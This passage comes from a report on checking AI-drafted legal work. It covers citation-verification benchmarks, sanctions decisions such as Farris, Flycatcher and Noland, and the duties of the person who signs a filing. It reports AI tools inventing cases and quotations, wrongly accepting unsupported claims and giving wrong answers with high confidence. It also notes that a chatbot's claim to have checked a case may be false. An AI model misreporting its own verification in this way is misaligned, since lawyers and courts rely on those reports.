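The answer key is also imperfect. Three legal analysts with litigation experience each labelled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended answers. On average, their labels matched Verma's for 88% of the citations from court opinions and 84% of those from briefs. One analyst agreed with only 70% of the labels for briefs. Some altered citations may therefore still have supported their statements, in which case the true recall is somewhat higher. Verma also assumed the original citations were correct. Liu and colleagues found real mistakes in lawyers' briefs when they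 built LePhantomCite, so a few of the apparent false alarms in Verma's test may have been real errors.

The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### When no source supports the statement

A source can fail to support a claim because it contradicts the claim or because it contains nothing on the point. Demir and Canbaz tested these cases separately by sorting claims into those that the judgment supports, those that it refutes, and those on which it provides no information. Across the seven models, 4.3% of the refuted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims on which the judgment provided no information. A model can usually find a contradiction in a particular passage, but it has to consider the whole judgment to establish that information is missing.

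The gap varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of the claims that had no basis in the judgment, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted under 4%. A language model, apparently Gemini 3 Flash itself, wrote the test claims from real judgments. Gemini's result therefore needs some caution, because a model may find claims in its own style easier to classify.

The same weakness appeared in Demir's test with missing holdings, where six generative models still chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of cases. In one question, the missing holding concerned what remedy a court could order. All six models chose the replacement, which came from a different case but also contained the word "remedy".

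A more cautious model makes fewer of these mistakes but rejects more correct holdings. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct one. It answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions where the correct holding was available, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%. A wrong choice can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary "none of these" means a lawyer has to spend time looking up the case.

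Requiring two models to agree is one way to manage this trade-off. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate generative model in the test, gave a wrong citation for 18.4% of questions when it worked alone. Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity had chosen the same option, and sent every other question to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, but needless reviews, in which the correct holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Over 1,000 questions, a firm would have about 90 fewer wrong citations and about 97 more needless reviews.

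Whether that is a worthwhile trade-off depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted lookup, and Demir knows of no study that has measured this. He calculated the best policy under several assumptions about the difference. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a wasted lookup, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

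The test covers only one kind of missing authority. In practice, a relevant case may come from the wrong jurisdiction, or a later court may have overruled it. Lawyers also rarely start with a list of five possible holdings, so the percentages do not apply directly to a finished brief.

### Real cases, false holdings: *Farris*

A check for invented cases would have found nothing wrong with the two briefs in *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. A drug offender was challenging an increase in his sentence for his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft. The lawyer worked on the principal brief for about six hours before filing it, and later admitted that he had not adequately verified what the AI had written.

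The Sixth Circuit found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a simple mix-up between cases was unlikely. The sources were genuine, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer. It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline.

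A quotation check could have caught all three false quotations if it had covered the federal sentencing guidelines as well as judgments, since one came from the guidelines' commentary. The briefs also misrepresented two holdings. According to the principal brief, the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. A model given the full judgment would have had a good chance of detecting this error, since the models in Demir and Canbaz's test caught 96% of reversed outcomes on average.

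The other misrepresentation, of *United States v. Anthony*, was subtler. The brief correctly stated that the court had set aside a sentence increase, but it attributed the decision to a lack of evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone. The defendant had actually conceded that he was a director and supervisor, and the court ruled for him on a narrow question of counting that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. To find that error, a reviewer had to check the court's reasoning as well as the result.

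## Errors that accurate citations do not reveal

The Sixth Circuit found the errors in *Farris* by comparing the briefs with the sources they cited. A text can pass that comparison and still be wrong. It may leave out an authority or a fact, rely on law that has since changed, use the law of the wrong jurisdiction, or misapply the correct law to the client's situation. To notice these errors, a reviewer usually needs information that is in neither the text nor the passages it quotes.

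### A correct quotation and the wrong deadline

Suppose a woman in the United States loses her job at a private company and believes the reason was her race. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, she must file a charge (a formal complaint) with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) before suing. She visits an advice centre 200 days after her dismissal, and a volunteer lawyer there asks an AI system to draft a memo.

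According to the memo, a worker must generally file a charge within 180 days, so this worker is too late. The memo cites 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-5(e)(1) and quotes "shall be filed within one hundred and eighty days".

The citation and the quotation are both correct. But the quoted sentence continues in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement provisions*, and an exception begins about 40 words after the quotation ends. A person who first started proceedings with a qualifying state or local agency has 300 days, or 30 days from receiving notice that the agency has ended its proceedings, whichever is earlier.

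Under the exception, the deadline becomes 300 days if a state or local agency enforces a law against employment discrimination on the same basis, according to the EEOC's *Time Limits For Filing A Charge*. The worker usually doesn't have to file with both agencies herself, because many of these agencies have worksharing agreements with the EEOC. Under such an agreement, a charge filed with one agency automatically counts as filed with the other, as Bloomberg Tax's *EEOC Cuts Funding to States’ Workplace Transgender Bias Probes* explains. The 300-day period applies in most states, according to the EEOC's *List of Fair Employment Practice Agencies*, an older notice.

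If this worker's state has such an agency, she may have up to 100 days left. Yet the memo would pass each step of a source check:

- **Existence:** The section exists, and a checker that covers statutes would find it.
- **Name:** The reference leads to the Title VII provision on filing charges, as the memo claims.
- **Quotation:** The quoted words appear in paragraph (e)(1).
- **Support:** The provision does set a general deadline of 180 days. The EEOC's own guidance introduces the deadline with "In general".

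A strict support checker that read the whole paragraph might flag the exception for the lawyer, but it could not determine from the statute whether the exception covers this worker. That depends on where she worked, the kind of discrimination she alleges, and which agencies the EEOC recognises. If nobody gave the AI system those facts, the memo should have included a request for them.

If the lawyer passes on the memo's conclusion, the worker may give up a claim she could still bring. By the time somebody corrects the advice, the longer deadline may have passed too. For a worker who asked on day 50, the same error would probably be harmless, since she would just think she had to file sooner than the law requires. The EEOC recommends filing as soon as a worker has decided to do so.

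Changing "180" to "300" would not fully correct the memo. A worker generally can't file with the EEOC until 60 days after proceedings begin at the state agency, unless that agency finishes earlier. The charge must therefore reach the state agency within 240 days to allow for the wait, according to the summary of *EEOC v. Commercial Office Products* (1988) on Justia, a free legal website. In an earlier case, *Mohasco v. Silver*, a New York worker's charge reached the EEOC on day 291. The trial court added the 60-day wait and concluded that the charge was 51 days late, according to the judgment on Justia.

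A state agency can waive its right to handle the charge first. Under the federal regulation that CaseMine reproduces, the charge then counts as filed on the date of the waiver and is timely if that date falls within the 300 days. The safest advice for the worker on day 200 is to file immediately. If she wants to wait beyond day 240, the lawyer first has to find out whether her state's agency has waived the 60 days.

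### Can a reviewer find an omission by reading the draft?

The 180-day memo omits an exception that appears in the very sentence it quotes. Other omissions are harder to find because the missing authority is in a document that the draft never mentions. Williams argues that reading the draft, however carefully, cannot solve this problem. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An omission leaves no trace in the output. A fabricated case is on the page, where a reviewer can look it up, but nothing on the page points to a missing case.
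2. The only way to find an omission is to redo the work that the tool was meant to do.
3. Reviewing the output therefore cannot satisfy the duty to review, "even in principle".

One reply is that an expert notices what is absent. An experienced employment lawyer who read "180 days" would probably ask which state the worker was in. Nothing in the memo suggests a second deadline, but the lawyer knows from earlier cases that one exists. Williams could answer that the lawyer is relying on research for previous clients rather than on the memo. But the lawyer has still found the error without repeating the research for this memo, so the second premise is too strong.

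This reply works only when the omitted material is something the expert already knows. The same lawyer may not have heard of a judgment issued last week, or may have forgotten a fact the client mentioned once in an email. A volunteer who normally handles housing cases may never have heard of the 300-day deadline. Williams's milder claim later in the paper, that a reviewer "will struggle to detect" an omission, is easier to defend.

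A second, independent search can also expose gaps. Williams reports that the New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research. In the worker's case, the volunteer could search the EEOC's website for the filing deadline before reading the memo. This would repeat only a small part of the AI system's work and might take a minute, since the guidance gives both deadlines in consecutive sentences.

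The value of a second search depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the AI system and the lawyer each miss a controlling authority in 20% of matters. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it in 4% of matters (0.2 × 0.2). If the lawyer uses the same tool or copies search terms from the draft, the two searches will tend to miss the same authorities, and the share of matters in which both miss one could stay close to 20%.

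Neither reply shows that reading the draft alone is enough, because the expert and the second search both bring in information from outside it. Williams's conclusion therefore holds if "reviewing the output" means only reading it. But the replies show that a reviewer can find some omissions without redoing all the work. Williams also accepts that when full verification takes a lot of work, lawyers can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts they can verify, redo the work, or accept some remaining risk and sign.

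A reviewer looking for missing arguments and authorities also has no obvious point at which to stop. Williams contrasts legal drafting with technology-assisted review, in which software searches a fixed collection of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. People can label a sample of that collection and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. A lawyer reviewing a draft has no comparable collection to sample, so a search that finds nothing new does not prove that the draft is complete.

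### Software that lists missing facts

Omissions are easier to find when everything that might be missing is in one document, such as the transcript of a deposition, which is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial. That transcript can still run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers find facts that an AI summary has left out.

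A language model first lists the key facts in the transcript, each with the page and line numbers that support it. A model then compares the summary with this list and rates each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The lawyer sees the missing and partial facts, can click through to the testimony, and decides which to add. The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same deposition and highlight facts that appear in only one.

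The software still redoes much of the work, as Williams's argument requires, but the lawyer does not have to reread the whole transcript for each possible gap. Its weak point is the list of facts. If the model misses an answer when it compiles the list, the prototype cannot report that the summary omits it. The model may also classify as minor a fact that decides the case, such as the date on which a worker first contacted a state agency.

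Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. They present it as a demonstration and give no figures for its accuracy or for how much it helps lawyers. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are several generations old, so newer models might compile better lists. But even a perfect list would cover only the transcript, so it could not reveal a second witness who contradicted the first or a statute that made the testimony irrelevant.

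### Omitting a case that hurts the client

In court, leaving out a legal authority can breach a professional duty. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct are a template for the rules that US states adopt. Under Rule 3.3(a)(2), a lawyer who knows of authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client's position must disclose it to the court if the opposing lawyer has not.

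In the invented dispute over the tenant's deposit, suppose the state's highest court has ruled that a landlord who forgot the deadline may still make claims against the deposit. The AI draft cites only older decisions in favour of tenants, all real and accurately quoted. If the tenant's lawyer knows about the ruling and the landlord's lawyer has not raised it, the tenant's lawyer must tell the court about it, but may still argue that it does not apply or that the court should change the rule.

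The duty covers only authority that the lawyer knows about. A lawyer who relies on the draft and never discovers the ruling may not breach this rule, though failing to research may breach the duty of competence. If a second search turns up the ruling, the lawyer can no longer leave it out.

### Law that has changed

A citation can become outdated without any change to its wording. Two sections of the federal regulations, 29 C.F.R. §§ 1601.74 and 1601.80, used to list the agencies that qualify a worker for the 300-day deadline. The EEOC's *FEP Agency Designation Procedures*, a rule that took effect on 16 July 2026, moved both lists to the Commission's website. A memo that cites § 1601.74 for the list may match many older legal guides, but a reader who looks up the section will not find the list.

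A draft can also treat a proposal as if it were already law. Federal employees have a separate complaint process and generally must contact a counsellor at their agency within 45 days. In August 2026 the EEOC voted to propose replacing this step with a complaint filed directly within 60 days, according to a note by the law firm Duane Morris, *EEOC Finalizes Strategic Plan And Proposes Overhaul Of Federal Sector Complaint Process* (2026). The 45-day deadline stands unless the EEOC adopts the proposal as a final rule, so an employee who relied on the 60 days too early could miss it by two weeks. The EEOC says the proposal would not affect private-sector workers, such as the one in the example.

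*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tests how AI systems handle a change in Indian contract law. When one party breaks a contract, a court can order it to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. Indian courts once had discretion over whether to grant this remedy, but a 2018 amendment made it the normal outcome, with some exceptions.

The researchers wrote 60 short scenarios based on known cases and removed the names, dates and places so that the systems could not simply recognise a famous case. Fifty covered established contract principles, and ten covered specific performance and the amendment. In early 2026 they gave the scenarios to three systems through their ordinary consumer apps: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the free version of Perplexity, and Meta AI in WhatsApp. They prompted each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive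 verdict, the supporting statute, and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

The main measure was the high-confidence error rate, the share of all 60 answers that were wrong and had a confidence of 9 or 10.

| Result | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on established principles | 46 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Correct on specific performance and the amendment | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
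| Wrong answers in total | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

Meta AI had the highest rate, 31.7%. It gave all 19 of its wrong answers a confidence of 9 or 10, so a user who trusted every answer with those scores would have accepted all 19. The rate covers the whole test, not just errors about outdated law. Only 5 of the 19 errors were in the group of questions on specific performance and the amendment.

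One scenario in that group shows how a source check can miss outdated law. In 2022 the Supreme Court of India ruled that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that judgment in 2024, leaving the question unsettled. Meta AI answered as if the question were settled, with a confidence of 10. A brief that quoted the 2022 judgment accurately would pass a lookup and a quotation check, though a citator should reveal the recall.

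Access to current sources did not prevent errors either. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, but it invented a seven-day notice period in a scenario where the amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice.

John and colleagues suggest that the systems favour older rules because so many judgments apply them, an effect they call "precedent overfitting". The scores provide only weak support for this explanation. Each system got one fewer answer right on the amendment group than on the preceding group, which covered damages and contract terms. Scores had also been falling across the earlier groups, so the later questions may have been harder. At least one of the ten scenarios in the amendment group was a control question about a different law.

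The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause and note that the prompt's demand for a definitive verdict may have raised the confidence scores. This possible effect matters most for the question about earlier contracts, where the right answer was that the law was uncertain. The errors still show that a user can't rely on a system's own confidence score to decide which statements of law need checking.

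### Law from the wrong place

A correct statement of one jurisdiction's law can be wrong in another. Williams cites a New York judge who identified "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings. For example, a filing may ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court. The cases it cites may be real and on point, but the trial judge must follow the decisions it omits.

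The name of a law does not always show which jurisdiction matters. Title VII is a federal statute, but its filing deadline depends on state and local law. According to the EEOC, a local law and agency can extend the deadline for other kinds of discrimination, but only a state law and a state agency can extend it for age discrimination, which a different federal statute covers.

A city might enforce its own ban on race and age discrimination in a state that has no law against either. A worker there who alleges both would have up to 300 days to file the race claim but only 180 to file the age claim. A memo that correctly gave 300 days for race but applied the same deadline to age could cause the worker to lose the age claim.

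### The right law and the wrong advice

A draft can state current law from the correct jurisdiction and still misapply it. A common mistake is counting a deadline from the wrong date. In an EEOC example, an employer demotes a worker because of race and fires the worker a year later for the same reason. A charge filed the day after the firing is in time for the firing but too late for the demotion. For ongoing harassment, however, the deadline runs from the last incident. A memo could quote the 300-day filing deadline correctly and still give the wrong date by treating a demotion as part of ongoing harassment.

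Advice can also conflict with what the client wants to achieve. Suppose the dismissed worker mainly wants her job back, and the memo recommends completing the company's internal grievance procedure before taking legal action. A friendly settlement could get her back to work sooner, but the EEOC warns that an internal grievance generally does not extend the time for filing a charge. If the procedure takes four months, she could lose her federal claim. A lawyer who understood her aim would tell her that she can pursue both at once.

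Contracts are especially vulnerable to these errors because many clauses cite no authority. Suppose a hospital hires a software company to store patient records, with the first year free and an annual fee thereafter. The hospital's lawyer asks an AI system for a clause that limits liability, and the system writes that neither party's total liability will exceed the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim. The clause is clear, follows a common commercial pattern, and may be valid.

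During the free year, however, the hospital pays no fees, so the limit is zero. If the company loses the patient records in month six, the hospital may recover nothing under the contract. The clause contains no citation for a source checker to test, and a lawyer who read it without the payment terms could reasonably approve it. After reading both, the lawyer could replace the formula with a fixed sum large enough to cover the loss.

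## What courts and professional rules require of the person who signs

The hospital's flawed contract clause could go unnoticed for years, but an opponent and a judge read a court filing sooner. Someone also has to sign the filing, and that person is responsible to the court for every citation, even if a colleague or an AI system wrote the filing.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs signatures in US federal trial courts. A lawyer signs for a client, and people without a lawyer sign for themselves. By presenting a paper to the court, the signer certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment, and that its factual claims and denials have a basis. The signer also certifies that the paper's legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. An invented case can't meet this last requirement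 because, as the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* held, a fake opinion is not existing law.

The certificate covers what the signer believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". It does not guarantee that the paper is right. If the tenant's lawyer reads *Harlow v. Pike*, considers the bad-faith condition, and makes a serious argument that the judge rejects, the lawyer has not breached Rule 11. A lawyer who cites *Harlow* without opening it has skipped the inquiry, although a court will probably find out only if the citation is wrong.

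Rule 11 does not define a reasonable inquiry. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said that lawyers must at a minimum read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist and are valid.

Appeals fall under other rules, including Rule 38 of the appellate rules, which lets a court award the other side costs and fees for a frivolous appeal. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (Bush, 2026), the Sixth Circuit applied Rule 38 to two lawyers whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. According to Judge Bush, the way a lawyer argues an appeal can make it frivolous even if a better argument was available. The court ordered the lawyers to pay the city's legal fees in all three appeals and double its costs. Rule 38 doesn't allow fines, so the court used its inherent power over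 its own proceedings to fine each lawyer $15,000.

Courts also differ on the state of mind they must find before imposing sanctions. Rule 38 allows sanctions for an inadvertently frivolous appeal. A judge in New York who raises the issue on her own under Rule 11 must find bad faith, which includes deliberately avoiding the truth. A lawyer who carelessly cites one invented case may therefore breach the duty to read it and still avoid sanctions in some courts.

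### Competence, candour and supervision

Lawyers also owe duties under their rules of professional conduct, which apply to advice and contracts as well as court filings. The duty of competence requires the knowledge, skill and preparation a task needs. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a lawyer argued that he had not known AI systems could invent legal authority. The court replied that the notes to California's competence rule already require lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

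New York's rule on candour, or honesty towards the court, forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law or leave an earlier one uncorrected (Rule 3.3(a)(1)). A lawyer who believes an AI-invented citation is real when filing it has made a false statement, but perhaps not knowingly. That defence ends when an opponent points out that the case does not exist, because the lawyer then has to correct the filing.

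The ABA's Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and assistants follow the professional rules. The California Court of Appeal adopted a Florida federal court's comparison of AI output to the work of a law clerk or intern, which a competent lawyer would check very carefully before filing. The comparison helps to show who is responsible, but it is less helpful as a guide to checking. A partner can ask a clerk whether she has read *Harlow* and expect a truthful answer, while a chatbot's statement that it has checked a case may be false.

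None of these duties depends on proof that AI wrote the text. In *Whiting*, the court issued an order asking the lawyers whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked their citations. They refused to answer and argued that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it. The court sanctioned them without expressly finding that they had used AI.

### Three rounds of AI review

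The clearest example of software replacing the signer's own check comes from a trademark case in New York. In June 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of several defendants, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later, another defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the brief's nonexistent citations and of quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Affable's lawyer blamed his lack of access to research databases and promised corrections but gave no date, so the other lawyer told the judge.

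In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. The lawyer testified that he had found cases through Google and then reviewed the brief with AI three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker from Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he didn't have time to go. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself.

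The lawyer suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not find this credible. She added that even if it were true, he would still have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read.

The decision gives too little detail about the three reviews to show how well the tools worked. The lawyer had told his opponent that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations". If that was true, all three reviews may have been unable to check those citations, and a fourth would not have fixed the problem.

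He made more errors while the judge was deciding what to do about the first ones. His written explanation attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article on a law firm's website. When he proposed "database reconciliation procedures", Failla replied that most lawyers call this "conducting legal research". A later brief cited a non-existent *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, although in an earlier letter he had correctly cited the *Himmelstein* case he meant.

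On 5 February 2026 Judge Failla struck out Affable's papers and entered default judgment against it. Affable lost because of its lawyer's conduct, before the court had considered its arguments for dismissal. She found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and stressed that he had kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. She also relied on the rule that clients are bound by what their lawyers do.

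Other courts have spared the client. The California Court of Appeal decided the *Noland* appeal on its merits because nothing indicated that the client knew about the fabrications, and the Sixth Circuit found no evidence that Whiting himself took part in the misconduct. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal in which the lawyer paid $5,000 for hallucinated material. The court also sanctioned the lawyer and the client, who had filed several motions himself, $2,500 each for a frivolous appeal.

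*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports a second decision in *Flycatcher* on 9 October 2026. The lawyer who reported the errors had asked for $43,086.59, and Affable's lawyer must pay him $38,877.59. The judge reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because Affable's lawyer practised alone and had limited means. The article calls the recipient the plaintiff's counsel, but Failla's February opinion shows that he represented a co-defendant.

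### Must the signer read every source?

The lawyer in *Noland* used a similar method. He wrote drafts of his appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors, and filed them without reading the enhanced versions. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated, though most of the cases were real. The court ordered him to pay $10,000, a figure it called conservative because he had expressed remorse and said the errors were unintentional.

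The court also said that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whether the citation came from AI or any other source. Bush repeated this sentence in *Whiting*. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), another California appeal panel cited *Noland* when it ordered a lawyer to explain his use of fabricated authority. The Daily Journal's *AI ethics and the lawyer's duty after Noland v. Land of the Free* misquotes the *Noland* sentence as ending with "personally read and confirmed as accurate".

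The main argument for this standard is that reading the cited cases catches different kinds of errors. The *Noland* court observed that if the lawyer had read his cases, he would have discovered that some did not exist, some did not contain his quotations and others did not support his claims. If the signer doesn't do this work, the court must. The judges in *Noland* spent time looking for invented authorities and then had to research the issues without useful help from the brief.

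Bush adds that judges rely on lawyers to describe the law and the record accurately. Once the lawyers in *Whiting* had broken that trust, the court had to verify everything they wrote, and it viewed their clients' cases with scepticism.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which gives lawyers non-binding advice on generative AI, instead bases the amount of independent verification that competence requires on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to reread them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool by comparing its summaries with a smaller set of contracts. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking than a general one, especially if the lawyer has experience with it.

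This flexibility makes sense because some mistakes do more harm than others. A bad suggestion in a list of possible arguments wastes a minute, and a lawyer who had to repeat all the work would gain little from using the tool. But a tool's legal branding is a weak reason to check less, since the faulty draft in *Farris* came from Westlaw's AI platform.

For court filings, the two standards differ mainly in who reads the sources. *Noland* requires the responsible lawyer to read them personally, while Opinion 512 leaves more room for a supervised team to do so. Opinion 512 separately requires lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court, including its citations and analysis, and to correct errors such as missing controlling authority. It therefore does not excuse a lawyer who files a brief unread because the software is usually right.

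### A brief with hundreds of citations

If a brief has 300 citations and it takes ten minutes to open each source and read the relevant passage, the reading alone takes 50 hours. If a court applies *Noland* literally, the signer has to do all of it, even if two capable associates have already read every source.

Under a more flexible approach, the associates would divide the citations and record what they found. The signer would then read the 30 or so sources the argument depends on and question the associates about the rest. This seems a better use of 50 hours, and somebody still reads each source. But it carries a legal risk for the signer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), under an earlier version of Rule 11, that a signer can't leave this responsibility to a trusted subordinate.

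Checking only a sample would be much riskier. If 6 of the 300 citations are false and the lawyer checks 30 at random, the lawyer has a 53% chance of missing all six. Sampling can show that a tool summarises contracts well enough for a particular purpose, but it is not enough to clear a brief for filing because, as Bush warns, even one fake case can lead to sanctions.

The strict standard does give a lawyer who must personally read 300 sources a good reason to cite fewer, which is useful because many long strings of citations add little to an argument. Even with fewer citations, a literal reading of *Noland* seems too strict if it gives no credit for a colleague's careful work. Requiring a competent person to read every cited source, and holding the signer answerable for the result, would keep most of the protection with less work for the signer.

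### A litigant with no paid database

Under Rule 11, a person without a lawyer who signs a court paper also certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. The statement in *Noland* refers to the responsible attorney, so it does not directly cover this person, but the ban on relying on invented law does. *7th Circ. Cautions Pro Se Litigants To Avoid AI-Induced Errors* (Bott, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, said AI has "great promise" for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The court added that they must still avoid misrepresentations in their filings.

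Suppose a tenant representing himself gets ten cases from a chatbot. He finds eight on a free website and reads them. The other two have only Westlaw numbers, so he cannot tell whether they are invented or just missing from the website. Under the strict standard, he has to leave both out. A flexible standard might take account of his limited means, but it is hard to see how he could cite a case he has never seen and still have made a reasonable inquiry.

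Affable's lawyer raised the same difficulty when he told the court that not everyone has access to the "walled garden[s] of Westlaw or Lexis". Failla agreed that this was technically true but called it a red herring. The *Himmelstein* case he had meant to cite was in the official reports and in other briefs in the lawsuit, and he had access to a library. She concluded that a lawyer who could not verify a citation "should not have cited it".

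That rule puts the tenant at a disadvantage. One of the two missing cases may be the best authority on his side, and his landlord's lawyer can open it in seconds. He could look for it at a public law library with Westlaw or Lexis, if he can reach one. Otherwise he can make the argument without the case, or tell the court he has seen a reference to a decision he cannot obtain. Courts can consider his circumstances when they decide on a penalty, but this does not help him obtain the judgment.

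### Errors in the other side's brief

Rule 11 covers the papers that a lawyer presents, so it does not expressly require lawyers to check an opponent's. In practice, courts depend on opponents to check each other's papers. A co-defendant's lawyer exposed the errors in *Flycatcher*, and a footnote in the city's brief prompted the court's investigation in *Whiting*. In *Noland*, the opposing side apparently noticed nothing until the court raised the issue. The court gave this as one reason for not ordering the lawyer who had cited the fake cases to pay the other side.

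The Seventh Circuit considered opposing counsel's role in *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026. The petitioner wanted the trial court to review a decision by the US immigration service, and the Seventh Circuit had to decide whether that court had jurisdiction. Her lawyer's brief cited two non-existent cases and contained a false quotation, all in the section on the standard of review, which describes how closely an appeals court examines the lower court's decision.

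The lawyer, a former chief federal immigration judge, denied using AI at the hearing. She later wrote to the court that she had copied the citations from another brief, which she could no longer find, and apologised for not verifying them, according to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). The court found her denial "plausible" and only admonished her, according to Bott's *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (2026). A court rule already forbade lawyers to "knowingly" misquote or miscite authorities, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Seventh Circuit Update*.

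The penalty was mild compared with the lawyer's loss of pay and removal in *Farris* four days later. The law firm Kegler Brown finds that both courts agreed on the duty to verify AI-generated work. The penalties may have differed because the lawyer in *Farris* had also misrepresented what real cases decided.

The Seventh Circuit also criticised the opposing lawyers for missing the false citations. It is less clear whether this amounts to a new duty. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, write only that the answer "may be edging toward yes". UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* already calls a diligent review of the other side's citations a "professional obligation". A commentator in the ABA Journal writes that lawyers who miss an opponent's AI errors may avoid sanctions, but that a court disappointed in their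 diligence may refuse the relief they ask for.

This is currently better described as an expectation that judges can enforce indirectly. It is reasonable for cases that matter to the dispute, because a lawyer can't answer an argument properly without reading its sources. The citations in *Dec* were easier to overlook, since opposing lawyers often agree on the standard of review and have little reason to examine the cases cited for it. A quick database lookup would still probably have exposed the two missing cases.

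Failing to catch hallucinated citations can affect more than one side. In a California dispute over custody of a pet dog, neither counsel nor the trial court detected them, according to the ABA Journal. The appeals court imposed stricter penalties in March 2026. Checking an opponent's brief also costs the client money, which the October award in *Flycatcher* partly addresses. The judge rejected the argument that the investigation was unnecessary and said the work had saved the court substantial time.

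### Rules written for AI

These American decisions rest on duties that would apply just as much to a citation copied from an old brief. Some authorities have added rules specifically about AI, such as Part 161, which New York's state courts have had since June 2026. State court rules do not govern federal filings like those in *Flycatcher*.

California Rule of Court 10.430 requires any court that allows its judges or staff to use generative AI to adopt a policy on it. For lawyers, the California Senate passed SB 574 in January 2026, which would put *Noland*'s "personally read and verified" standard into statute. That would make it harder for a later court to soften the standard, including for a team that divides up 300 citations.

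England has so far relied mainly on existing duties. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and a solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

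*Ayinde* is more specific than *Noland* about where to check. The court's list of authoritative sources includes the government's legislation website and the National Archives' database of judgments, both free, and official law reports and reputable commercial databases. The court also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply, and that courts may ask in future cases whether they did.

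The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has gone further with a practice note on generative AI that took effect in February 2025. If a lawyer uses generative AI to prepare written submissions, the author must verify that the authorities and references exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case, and must state in the submissions that this was done. The author may not rely solely on a generative AI tool for the check, so three rounds of review by generative AI tools, with no human check, would breach the practice note.

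The ban does not cover rule-based lookup software, which does not generate text. An author could use it to establish that a case exists, but would need another way to establish that the case is relevant. Relevance is also not enough to show support, since *Harlow v. Pike* is relevant to the tenant's dispute but does not support the draft's claim.

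## What makes a human review substantive

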